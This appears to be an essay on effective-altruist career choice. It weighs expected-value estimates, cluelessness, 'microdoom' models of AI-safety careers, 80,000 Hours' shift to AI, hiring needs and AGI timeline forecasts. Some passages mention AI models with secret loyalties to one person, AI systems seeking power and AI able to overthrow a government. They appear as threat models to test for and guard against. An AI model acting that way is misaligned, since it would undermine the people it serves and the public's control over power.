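### From a draft rule to the far future

Suppose Anna takes the government job, and her office is writing rules for AI models that will help run the police and the army. She drafts a clause that requires outside testers to check whether a model would secretly follow one person's illegal orders. The clause will affect the far future only if several things happen in turn. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

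| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The final rule includes the test, and would not have done so without Anna | 5% |
| The rule is still in force when a company offers a model that could help someone seize power | 30% |
| The test finds a secret loyalty that other checks missed, and the government refuses the model | 2% |
| Otherwise, someone would have used the model to take power | 10% |
| Their regime, or its values, would have lasted as long as civilisation | 20% |

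The product is

0.05 × 0.30 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.000006

or six in a million. If the stakes are anything like those in the last section, that is a large effect for one clause. But the estimate is fragile. Halving all five probabilities divides it by 32, to about one in 5 million, and doubling them all raises it to about one in 5,000. Anna might know enough about her office to defend the 5%. Nobody has good evidence for the 2% or the 20%.

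Only the last step requires anything to persist. If Anna thinks that every regime falls eventually, she can stop at the fourth step and still have a 3 in 100,000 chance of preventing a dictatorship of ordinary length. The chain also leaves out other ways the clause could help, such as another country copying it.

It also leaves out harm. The same rule might shut out smaller companies and leave power with the largest one. If that had a four in a million chance of producing a permanent dictatorship, the net benefit of Anna's work would fall to two in a million. At eight in a million, the expected harm would exceed the benefit. The answer then depends on the difference between two very small probabilities, and she can't measure either.

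### Do we live at the hinge of history?

Even if the chain holds, someone in 2100 or 2500 might have better chances to shape the future than Anna does. Parfit thought otherwise, writing that we live during the "hinge of history". In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill turned this into a question about when to use resources. He defined how influential a time is by how much expected good a unit of resources can do if spent directly at that time rather than invested. He asked whether we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

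MacAskill's first argument was that living at the hinge of history would be an extraordinary coincidence. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in 100 million. To raise that to one in ten, we would need evidence about 10 million times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. A well-run medical trial with a just-significant result gives a factor of around three, and the case for a hinge rests on informal arguments. MacAskill also found the claim suspicious, as a card player would doubt the shuffle if the whole deck were dealt in perfect order. When our reasoning puts us at the centre of history, it is more likely that we have made a mistake. People have believed before that their own time was uniquely important. More than 2,000 years ago Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin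 in China, urged him to conquer the other states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

The second argument was that people have become more influential over time, mainly by learning more. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and had no idea that humanity might last for billions of years. That person would have done more good by leaving money to us than by spending it. Scientists only worked out the idea of nuclear winter in the 1980s. If knowledge keeps growing, our descendants should be able to spend money better than we can.

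MacAskill thought the best evidence on the other side was the speed of economic growth. If the world economy grew by even 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. So growth this fast must be brief, and a brief period in which people invent many technologies is a likely time for them to invent a decisive one. But he thought this pointed to the next few thousand years, and gave little reason to favour our century over the next.

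Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects to the way MacAskill set up the odds. Parfit called this period decisive because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that it does and then counts the trillions of people who follow. Suppose instead that the size of the future population is uncertain. If N is the number of people from now on, in millions, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N, which is very different from 1 divided by the average of N. A 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people then alive are the last makes this probability at least

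0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 0.000013

or about one in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times the one in a million trillion that MacAskill gets for a future of a trillion trillion people. For the generation as a whole, the same assumption gives a prior of at least 10%, because if it is the last, it is automatically the most influential one left.

Mogensen also doubts that influence has risen, because people in 1600 helped cause everything that followed, including us. MacAskill can rank their influence below ours only by leaving out what they could have achieved through investment, and he never draws a clear line between investing and spending. He counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count spreading lasting values through a religion as spending. Anna would have trouble saying whether training a colleague in AI testing is investment or spending.

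MacAskill now works mainly on preparing for advanced AI. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that since 2017 he had informally compared two ways to make predictions. One is to assume that broad trends will continue and that our time is not special. The other is to work from how particular things behave, such as the exponential spread of a virus. He thought the second had done better on COVID-19, solar power and AI. He also said that AI companies were increasing their investment at a rate that is possible only once, while AI grows from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. He added that superforecasters, people with unusually good records in prediction contests, did not share many of his views.

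A few successful predictions come nowhere near shifting the odds by a factor of 10 million, so by the standard of his own paper they should not have changed his view much. The investment argument justifies more of the change. In the paper, he allowed that someone who gives a 10% chance that the most influential period comes during unusually fast growth should give at least a 10% chance that we live in or near it. The same reasoning applies to AI. Someone who thinks that its arrival has a 10% chance of being the decisive event, and that it is happening now, need not start by treating us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. They still need good reasons for both beliefs, but whether they have them is a more ordinary question.

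He has also changed his mind about how early work can matter. In 2012 and 2013 he attended seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and found them frustrating, because he thought such speculative ideas would have little impact. He now calls them enormously influential. One success picked out afterwards is weak evidence of how often early work matters, and plenty of other seminars in those years presumably changed nothing. Still, it shows that ideas can shape a field ten years before most people take an interest in it.

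### What happens to the case for waiting

If later people will have better opportunities, the obvious response is to save for them. This view, patient longtermism, gets much of its appeal from compound interest. Thornley notes that a dollar earning 5% a year becomes about $17,000 in 200 years. If that return is one percentage point higher than the world economy's growth rate, the investor's share of the economy also rises sevenfold.

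Waiting can also be justified if people will know more later. In MacAskill's example, a sum of money does one unit of good if spent correctly and none otherwise. The person who has it now has a 60% chance of choosing the right use, while a later person would have an 80% chance. Passing the money on raises its expected value from 0.6 to 0.8 units, so it is worth giving up as much as 0.2 units to do so.

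Transformative AI shortens the time available. If the main decisions happen in 20 years, the dollar reaches only $2.65 before then, and spending it now is better if today's opportunities are more than 2.65 times as good. The date is uncertain, so suppose instead that every year brings a 5% chance that a lock-in or some other disaster makes savings useless for influencing the long term. The dollar's average value then changes each year by a factor of

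1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975

After 200 years it is worth about 61 cents, not $17,000.

Saving for a few years can still make sense. Shares in AI companies might grow much faster than 5% a year. If, to take a hypothetical figure, they returned 30% a year for a decade, a dollar would be worth over $8 on average, even with the same yearly risk. Waiting a few years to learn more can also make sense, because AI systems may soon be able to answer questions that would take people decades. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that many of the problems raised by advanced AI can wait until superintelligent systems can help, but that some cannot. Deciding who controls those systems presumably cannot wait, since whoever controls them will choose which questions they work on.

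### Unforeseeable effects

Anna may think that the time to act is now and still not know whether an action will do good. The philosopher James Lenman illustrated this difficulty with a story that Shiller quotes. A hundred years before the birth of Jesus, a bandit named Richard burns a village in what is now southern Germany but, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman named Angie, who is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. According to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong, Richard should perhaps have killed her, though he could not possibly have known that. Lenman concluded that we are almost entirely ignorant of the overall consequences of what we do, and offered this as a reason to reject consequentialism.

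Greaves thinks there is a good answer for a case like Richard's. Killing Angie could also have led to a Hitler by some other route, and Richard had no reason to think this more or less likely than sparing her leading to one. The two possibilities cancel out in his expectations, though not in what actually happens, so he should go by the effect he can foresee, which is that sparing Angie saves her life. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* makes the weaker claim that baseless speculation gives nobody a reason to change their estimate of the value of saving a life.

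Long-term effects pose a harder problem when there are real reasons to expect good ones and real reasons to expect bad ones. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and her example is bed nets. Preventing children's deaths from malaria probably changes the size of the population, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them. People therefore disagree about whether the population would grow or shrink, and also about whether a larger one would be good. Charities that provide health care may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. Together, these effects could outweigh the lives saved, and the arguments about them do not cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem wider than Greaves believes.

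Many economists and philosophers would tell Anna to settle on a best guess for every probability and maximise expected value as usual. Greaves accepts that this may be right, but she explores the alternative view that when the evidence is this unclear, a reasonable person should hold a set of probability estimates without choosing among them.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, combines such sets with the maximality rule, under which someone should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every estimate in the set. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, whose bed nets save a young child's life for about $4,500, with Make-A-Wish, which spends about $7,500 to give a sick child a special experience. On longtermist assumptions, a change in extinction risk as small as 10⁻²⁰ could outweigh the direct benefits of either, and nobody can rule out that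 bed nets raise the risk by that much. Some estimates in the set may therefore favour Make-A-Wish, and if so, a person who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the bed nets.

Mogensen admits that he cannot prove the estimates must spread so widely and that he relies on intuition for this step. The rule also has odd results. Suppose one bet pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry, and a second does the reverse. Together they guarantee $5, but someone with a wide enough range of estimates for rain may turn down both, one after the other. If a theory implies that bed nets are no better a choice than Make-A-Wish, it is reasonable to suspect the theory. But that suspicion does not show which part is wrong, and even best guesses about the far future are uncertain.

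### Is it enough to reduce one clear risk?

People who work on existential risk can reply that they only have to make one terrible outcome less likely, which does not require forecasting the next million years. Someone who finds an asteroid on course for Earth can help save humanity without knowing anything about the politics of the year 3000.

The reply lets Anna ignore most unforeseeable effects. Her clause will change which children her colleagues have, but she has no reason to expect those children to make a dictatorship more or less likely. She can ignore nearly all of history for the same reason. She still has to believe that a future without the dictatorship would be better, but that is easier to accept than most claims about the far future.

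It does not rule out systematic effects on the same risk. A testing rule can change which companies build advanced AI, how fast they work and how much officials trust the results. Mogensen also points out that there is little good evidence that efforts to reduce extinction risk work. Suppose Anna accepts the estimate of six in a million for the intended effect but thinks side effects could change the risk by up to two in a million either way. The net benefit is then between four and eight in a million, so the clause is beneficial on every estimate. If side effects could be as large as ten in a million, the range runs from a harm of four in a million to a benefit of 16 in a million, and the maximality rule does not settle the choice. An asteroid survey has few ways to affect politics, so it passes this test much more easily than most work on AI.

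Even with the wider range, the rule allows Anna to draft the clause, though it doesn't require her to prefer that to leaving it out. If she uses a best guess instead, and harmful and helpful side effects seem equally likely, the expected benefit is still six in a million. Either way, she would gain from narrowing the range before the rule takes effect, for example by asking a small AI company what the test would cost it.

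## How much difference can one career make, and is AI the best place for it?

Anna got her six in a million by following one clause through a chain of events. Another method is to estimate how far everyone working on the risks from AI could lower those risks together, then work out what one more person would add. The usual unit is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, someone who averts one microdoom saves about 8,000 people now alive, in expectation. The charity evaluator GiveWell recommends health charities that save a life for roughly $5,000, so a donor would have to give them $40 million to save as many.

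### The microdooms model

The simplest version assumes that the total benefit rises with the logarithm of the workforce, so every doubling adds the same amount. Let N be the number of people who now work on AI safety, meaning work to prevent catastrophes caused by AI. Let M be the ideal size of that workforce, and A the total reduction in risk that M people would achieve. One more person then lowers the risk by

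A × ln((N + 1)/N) ÷ ln(M)

The model's author set A at 20%, N at 350 and M at 100,000, which gives

0.20 × ln(351/350) ÷ ln(100,000) = 0.20 × 0.002853 ÷ 11.513 = 0.0000496

or just over 49 microdooms. The 20% is an absolute reduction, for example from a 30% risk to a 10% risk, so the sum makes sense only for people who think the danger is at least that large. The formula also implies that the first 350 people have already achieved about half of the reduction, and that the next 99,650 would achieve the rest.

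The field has grown since. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put it at about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The author estimated these numbers from staff pages, LinkedIn and published output. One reader noticed that every revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the current count was probably 50–100% too low. 80,000 Hours (2026) speaks of a few thousand people. With A and M unchanged, the model gives these results:

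| People already in the field | Microdooms averted by one more |
|---|---|
| 350 | 49.6 |
| 1,100 | 15.8 |
| 1,650 | 10.5 |
| 2,200 | 7.9 |
| 3,000 | 5.8 |

The size of the ideal workforce has little effect on the results, since raising it from 100,000 to 10 million lowers every figure by less than 30%. But the results are proportional to A, so someone who thinks that even an ideal workforce would cut the risk by only two percentage points would need to divide every figure by ten.

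Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes allows a rough check of the figures in the table. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, $1 billion would avert 2,000 microdooms, and a career that costs $5 million in salary and overheads would avert ten, which is close to those figures. At the 0.1% risk that Greaves and MacAskill used, the same career would avert 0.05. Much of the gap between modest and enormous estimates comes from how likely people think the catastrophe is.

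The logarithmic model treats everyone as equally useful. A second version uses a Pareto distribution in which 10% of the workforce has 90% of the impact, and assumes that 350 people together lower the risk by ten percentage points. The mean is then 286 microdooms averted per person, but the median is only 31. Someone at the 90th percentile averts 269, so more than 90% of people fall below the mean. If 1,100 people produce the same total reduction, the mean falls to 91 and the median to about ten.

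Someone who knows nothing about their own ability should expect to have the average impact, because they might be one of the few people who matter most. But most people have some evidence, and a student with published research can reasonably expect more impact than one who has applied for the same kind of job 20 times without getting an interview. Employers also tend to hire the strongest applicants first, so the next person to join will probably be below the existing average.

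### Converting a career into donations

In April 2026, a first-year university student who was choosing between AI safety research and starting a company to fund donations published a calculator for the purpose. It multiplies the risk reduction that one researcher causes by the number of people at stake and by the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's charities. The main inputs were:

- a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe
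- 3.6 years of work, from graduation in May 2029 until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work
- 30% of an average researcher's output in the first two years and 70% after that, which makes 1.7 years of average work, compared with about 15,000 for the whole field
- a 5% relative fall in risk each time the field's total research doubles
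- a deduction of 70% because somebody else might have done the job
- 90 billion people at stake, including future generations, with a discount for other ways humanity could die out
- $4,000 per life saved

The calculator values the career at $13.6 million. To do as much good through GiveWell, the student would have to donate about $5.1 million a year until AGI arrives. However, the published inputs produce only about half of the $13.6 million. Adding 1.7 years of research to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling, which removes about 0.0008% of the risk. After the other steps, this comes to roughly 1,700 lives, or just under $7 million. This factor-of-two difference is small compared with the doubts about the inputs.

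The student wrongly credited the 0.75% risk to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. A member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%. The group also never made the January 2026 forecast of AGI that the student cited. The student had used an AI model to find sources, and in a correction that May could not say where the 0.75% came from and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. The student now endorses the calculation only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Using 25% would multiply the result by 33, and using the 0.38% that superforecasters gave in a 2022 tournament would halve it.

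The 0.75% is a sceptical estimate, but counting 90 billion people is a generous assumption. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive reduces the figure from $5.1 million a year to about $450,000. Few graduates could donate even that much, though a successful founder might be able to.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, posted on the forum LessWrong the same month, measures the benefit in years of life and gives a much wider range. In the low case, extinction is 30 years away, and 10,000 researchers working for 20 years have a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point. Each year of work then saves about 40 years of life, or one person's life, which is slightly less than someone could achieve by donating £3,000 a year. In the median case, extinction is ten years away, and 2,500 researchers working for five years have a 50% chance of lowering the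 risk by five percentage points. Each year of work then saves a million years of life, or one life for every five minutes of work. A donor would need to give £62.5 million a year to match it. The post leaves a high case, in which people live for 10¹⁰⁰ years, unfinished because the numbers became too large for the calculator.

The results are easier to compare in microdooms:

| Estimate | Size of field | Microdooms per person |
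|---|---|---|
| Pareto version, mean | 350 | 286 |
| Pareto version, median person | 350 | 31 |
| Logarithmic model, updated | 1,100 | 16 |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, median case | 2,500 | 10 |
| Student's calculator | 1,100 | 0.02–0.04 |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, low case | 10,000 | 0.01 |

One person changes the risk by nearly the same amount in the student's calculator and the low case, but the first result sounds like a fortune and the second like a small monthly donation. The student counts future generations and assigns the whole effect to 3.6 years. The low case counts only the last ten years of life that people now alive would lose, and spreads the effect over 20 years of work.

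For comparison, someone in an ordinary well-paid job who gives $20,000 a year to GiveWell's charities for 20 years saves 80 people at $5,000 a life, equivalent to 0.01 microdooms if only people alive today count. On the lowest estimate, a career in AI safety does no more for those people than this giving does, but on the updated logarithmic model it does over a thousand times more. The donor could also give to AI safety, so a fairer comparison, which readers of the student's post suggested, is between doing the research and paying someone else to do it.

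### What these sums leave out

A person choosing a job needs to know the marginal impact, which is what changes if one more person joins the field. People often calculate the average impact instead, by dividing the whole field's achievements by the number of people in it. If returns are logarithmic, the average is ln(N) times the marginal impact in a field of N people, or 7.8 times for 2,500 people. Dividing by 7.8 reduces the ten microdooms in the median case of *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* to about 1.3, and £62.5 million a year to £8 million. The Pareto mean of 286 also measures average impact, which is why it is almost six times the 49.6 that the logarithmic model gives for a field of the same size. Real returns may be less smooth. A gifted researcher may get nowhere alone but succeed with a hundred colleagues, in which case the people who complete the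 team add more than the average.

Even marginal impact can overstate what Anna would achieve, because the job may not stay empty if she turns it down. Her counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what happens if she doesn't. If the runner-up would do 90% as well, Anna adds only 10% of the job's value, not counting whatever the runner-up does instead.

The student had found no measurement of replaceability and guessed at the 30%. In *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, leaders of effective altruist organisations put dollar values on hiring their first choice instead of their second, and on hiring anybody at all instead of leaving the post empty:

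| | First choice over second | Any hire over an empty post |
|---|---|---|
| Junior post | $88,737 | $272,222 |
| Senior post | $455,278 | $1,450,000 |

In both rows, the gap between the top two candidates is about a third of the value of filling the post, close to the student's guess. These are opinions from a small group of people whom the organisers chose partly for their work on funding and branding, and they cover more than AI. They also don't account for where the runner-up goes. If that person takes another useful job in the same field, Anna's decision still adds a whole extra worker to it, so deducting two thirds is too much.

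Several people can also claim credit for the same result. Suppose a grantmaker funds a course, the course's organizer persuades an engineer to change fields, and the engineer averts ten microdooms by finding a flaw. If all three people were necessary, each can truthfully claim ten microdooms, but the world is only ten microdooms safer.

Scaling an estimate up to the whole field can catch this kind of inflation. Anna's clause was worth six microdooms on her invented probabilities. If 3,000 people each did something equally valuable every year, the risk would fall by 1.8 percentage points a year, or 18 points in a decade. She should lower her estimate unless she thinks the danger is that large and the field that effective, or that her clause is far more valuable than most people's work.

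The total is the hardest number to defend, because nobody has measured how much a doubling of research lowers the risk. The student's 5% traces back to a suggestion in a forum comment. Even if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 50%, Anna can infer little from that about her chance of preventing one. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* describes a case where God has tossed a coin that gives everyone a 50% chance of going to hell, and a stranger promises to save them all in return for a wallet. The danger is large, but the chance that handing over the wallet makes any difference is still tiny.

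These models also leave out the harm that safety research could do. *When is AI safety research harmful* describes one way this could happen. Research that makes AI systems do what people want also makes them more useful, so companies deploy more of them, and if safety is very hard, some of the systems that look safe will not be. One reader of the student's post suggested that nobody should start a career in AI safety without a theory of how past safety work did damage and a plan for avoiding it. Suppose a doubling of research has a 90% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 10% chance of raising it by a tenth. The expected cut then falls only from 10% to 8%. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the expected benefit would be zero, and if harm were more likely, the field would do more good by shrinking.

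### Why 80,000 Hours put AI first

Since nobody can trust the totals from expected value calculations, career advisers rank causes on broader grounds. 80,000 Hours does not take these calculations literally, though it considers them an underrated way to handle uncertainty.

80,000 Hours has ranked the risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also researched careers in many other areas. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that its new effort would go to AI. Its staff thought AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They also thought that laws and norms were not yet in place, so people who entered the field soon could still influence them, and that the organisation was well placed to help people do so. Existing articles on other problems would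 stay online, and the job board would still list other jobs, though with a higher bar. 80,000 Hours called the decision a bet that might not pay off, and said that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI.

In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours calls the existential-scale problems from advanced AI the most pressing "by a considerable margin". These problems include AI systems that seek power for themselves, people who use AI to seize power, and biological weapons that AI makes easier to design. 80,000 Hours thinks AI systems that can do most economically valuable intellectual work will probably exist by 2040, and potentially much sooner. It also argues that these problems are neglected, since a few thousand people work on them, compared with millions on conventional social issues.

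AI easily comes out ahead in that last comparison, but someone already willing to choose an unusual cause also has to compare it with other neglected problems, such as preventing pandemics or nuclear war, which don't employ millions either. The argument from timing is stronger. If institutions are now setting rules that will last, the same work may achieve less in 2036, whereas most of the diseases that health charities fight will probably still exist.

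But the announcement originally referred to AGI by 2030. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade", explaining that it now considers AGI more likely to arrive in 2030–2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance. It kept its strategy, which is reasonable because a decade is still short compared with a career. Keeping it also shows that the case does not depend on the earliest dates.

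### Objections to the shift

Some critics accepted that AI matters most but still thought the organisation had made a mistake. When 80,000 Hours (2025) posted the announcement for the effective altruism community, one reader replied that new projects could not quickly replace a career service that covered many causes and had 13 years of refinement and public trust. The reader wanted that service to continue, with the AI work under a separate name. Even if transformative AI were five years away, the reader argued, the world would still need experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics, and people to reduce human and animal suffering in the time left.

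80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website, but that the real choice was how to use its existing staff. It said its main site did not convey how urgent it thought AI was. It agreed that work on present suffering is incredibly valuable, conceded that other areas would become more neglected, and referred people to two other advisers, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

The two sides were partly talking about different things. 80,000 Hours still describes itself as cause-neutral, meaning it would change its focus if it no longer believed AI was the most pressing problem. The critic missed having an adviser that helps people work on many problems, whichever one it ranks first. An organisation can be neutral in choosing its focus and still have little to offer a vet who wants to improve conditions on farms. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reported 50 staff. Focusing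 on AI could be the best use of their time without being the best career choice for every reader.

Another commenter, untanglerfish, asked 80,000 Hours to commit publicly to returning to its broader focus if, for example, AI investment fell below a set amount or models failed a set benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said it would identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. In its 2026 strategy, it promises to change course if its view of AI changes, but it sets no such threshold.

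For an individual, personal fit may matter more than any of this. In the Pareto version of the microdooms model, a person at the 90th percentile has almost nine times the impact of the median person. If impact in pandemic prevention is distributed the same way, a 90th-percentile virologist who would be only a median AI researcher would do more good by staying in biology, unless the median AI researcher has about nine times the impact of the median person in pandemic prevention. Many people in the field think AI work has at least that large an advantage, but few would claim to know the ratio that precisely.

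Crowding lowers that ratio each year. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical staff grow by about 21% a year and non-technical staff by 30%. At a combined rate of 25%, the value of one more person in the logarithmic model falls by a fifth every year. After ten years the field would have about 10,000 people, and one more person would avert 1.7 microdooms instead of 15.8. That is still far above the benchmark of 0.01 for a regular donor. Crowding alone would therefore not reverse the ranking for someone who accepts the model's other assumptions, but it could for someone who starts from an estimate near the bottom of the range.

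Another worry is that fast growth lowers the quality of the work. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that grantmakers and training programmes can keep their standards high, and that more people will probably achieve more in total even if the average researcher is worse. This is persuasive about the total, but it doesn't help someone judge whether they personally would add much.

### Global health and animal welfare

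Transformative AI could also reduce the value of work on other causes. A child whom a bed net saves from malaria might die a few years later in an AI catastrophe, or might have survived without the net because AI had helped to end malaria. The student's calculator allowed for both. It gave a 28.5% chance that AI soon solves most global health problems, in which case a donation keeps 10% of its value. It gave a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, in which case about 3% remains, and a 71.3% chance that AGI does not arrive in the period, in which case nothing is lost. The average is

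0.285 × 0.10 + 0.002 × 0.03 + 0.713 × 1 ≈ 0.74

so the donation loses only a quarter of its value. If the chance that AI soon solves these problems were 80%, the donation would still keep over a quarter. Next to the thousandfold disagreements about AI careers, even that is a modest discount.

Health work also has much better evidence. Researchers can run a trial that compares deaths in two groups of villages, and drop a programme that fails. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may never learn whether the work helped. This is a reason to trust a claim of 80 lives saved more than a claim of 80,000, though it does not show that the larger claim is a thousand times too high.

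Counting only people alive today, Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that the cost-effectiveness of AI spending and bed nets differs by a factor of about three at most. Someone who accepts those figures and would be four times better at running vaccination programmes than at AI policy would do more good running vaccination programmes. Estimates that favour AI by a large multiple rely on a much higher estimate of the risk or on counting future generations.

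The comparison with animal welfare is harder still, because none of the estimates of a career's impact include animals. Campaigners persuade food companies to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. Such a pledge may spare many hens years of confinement, but it achieves almost nothing if humanity goes extinct first. 80,000 Hours includes the welfare of animals, and possibly of digital minds, in its definition of doing good. Its ranking therefore depends on how much AI will affect all of them, and on how much weight a hen's suffering deserves relative to a human life. Someone who gives that suffering a lot of weight and doubts that anyone can predictably influence the far future has a good case for working on farm animal welfare.

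### Which jobs are hard to fill

When suitable people are scarce, each one is harder to replace, so it matters which jobs employers struggle to fill. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of organisations working on AI described the people they find hardest to hire. Few are researchers, and the list includes chiefs of staff, who help a leader run an organisation, people with policy experience, and Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know the field. One to three years of general policy experience is enough for many policy jobs, which is encouraging for Anna.

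MATS Research, which trains people for the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that organisations had plenty of promising junior applicants for research posts but too few senior researchers to supervise them, so they hired only people who needed little help. About 20 research fellowships expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, at least as many as work in the entire field, by the most widely used count. One more junior researcher may therefore add little, while one more person able to supervise five juniors could make all five useful. MATS Research also found that many governance candidates with strong technical skills did not know how government works and could learn much of this only on the job.

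*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) examined three years of postings on the 80,000 Hours job board. Research skills appeared in 43% of the postings, policy in 24% and information security in 19%. At AI companies, information security appeared in 49% and research in 37%. Among leadership posts, 52% called for management skills and only 9% for research. These figures measure demand but not how many good applicants each post attracted, and they exclude the many senior jobs that organisations fill without advertising.

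Funders also report shortages of grantmakers and founders. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire that money would usually go unspent. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate of ten microdooms averted per $1 billion, $30 million averts 0.3 microdooms, but the grantmaker shares the credit with everyone who does the funded work. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, another post about Coefficient Giving's work, lukeprog (2025) reports that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they want to support, such as policy advice in important countries that the field has neglected.

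Some people in AI safety conclude that newcomers should help build the field instead of joining a research team. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* argues that an hour spent well on developing talent and infrastructure can lead to many hours of direct work. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* claims that many of the marginal hires at large safety organisations would achieve more by starting or joining capacity-building projects. Fieldbuilding multiplies a person's impact only if the recruits then find work that lowers the risk. Training another 50 junior researchers does not achieve this while nobody can supervise them.

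Nearly all this evidence comes from organisations that train, place or recruit people for the field, and they have an interest in attracting applicants. There can also be many applicants but a shortage of suitable ones. Employers report that some operations jobs attract hundreds of applications, but fewer than five from people who meet the main requirements. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that employers mostly want people who care about AI risk and can lead work independently from the start, though they need not have spent years in the field. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) is a first-person account by someone without a research or policy background who followed the standard advice for six months and still had no contracted work. One case can't show how common this is, but even if organisations need generalists,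 they may not hire a particular one.

Before Anna accepts the government job, she can ask how long the post has been vacant and how many good candidates applied. If the office has been looking for eight months and would otherwise leave the post unfilled, most of what she achieves there would not happen without her. If the second choice is a former colleague with the same skills, she might do more good by leaving the job to that person and applying somewhere that can't find anybody.

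## Which years should a plan aim at when nobody knows when the change will come?

Suppose the office has been looking for eight months and wants Anna to start in January 2027. Her other offer, the two-year master's course, would keep her out of government until the end of 2028. She would lose very little by studying for two years if transformative AI were certain to arrive in 2050, but she would graduate too late if it were certain to arrive in 2028. Some well-informed people expect it close to 2028, and others close to 2050.

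### When forecasters expect it

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives one of the earlier dates. He sees a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. By minimal AGI he means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later.

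Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In late November 2026 he debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50% (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research without more chips. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate their research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, also thinks the change could come early. He gives a one in three chance that, unless companies slow down, an AI system able to overthrow the government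 will exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

The latest dates come from a panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. AGI here means a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

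These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the probabilities by 0.8 to account for this gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so by the experts' estimates AGI becomes more likely than not some years after 2050.

Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Matching most people is much easier than beating the best professionals cheaply in every office job. But Legg's definition of full AGI is about as demanding as the panel's, apart from the cost limit, and his figures imply it will be met between about 2031 and 2034. The panel's experts give less than a 20% chance that their own definition will be met by then.

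Some evidence suggests that the panel is too cautious about the near term. The evaluator METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, in hours of skilled human work. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This is weaker evidence about when AI will do the work of lawyers and managers.

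Many of the early forecasts extrapolate from software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Kokotajlo and two colleagues, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI had made engineers at AI companies twice as fast. He estimated that the gain over unaided work, measured as the speed-up minus 1, doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and leads to the spring of 2028.

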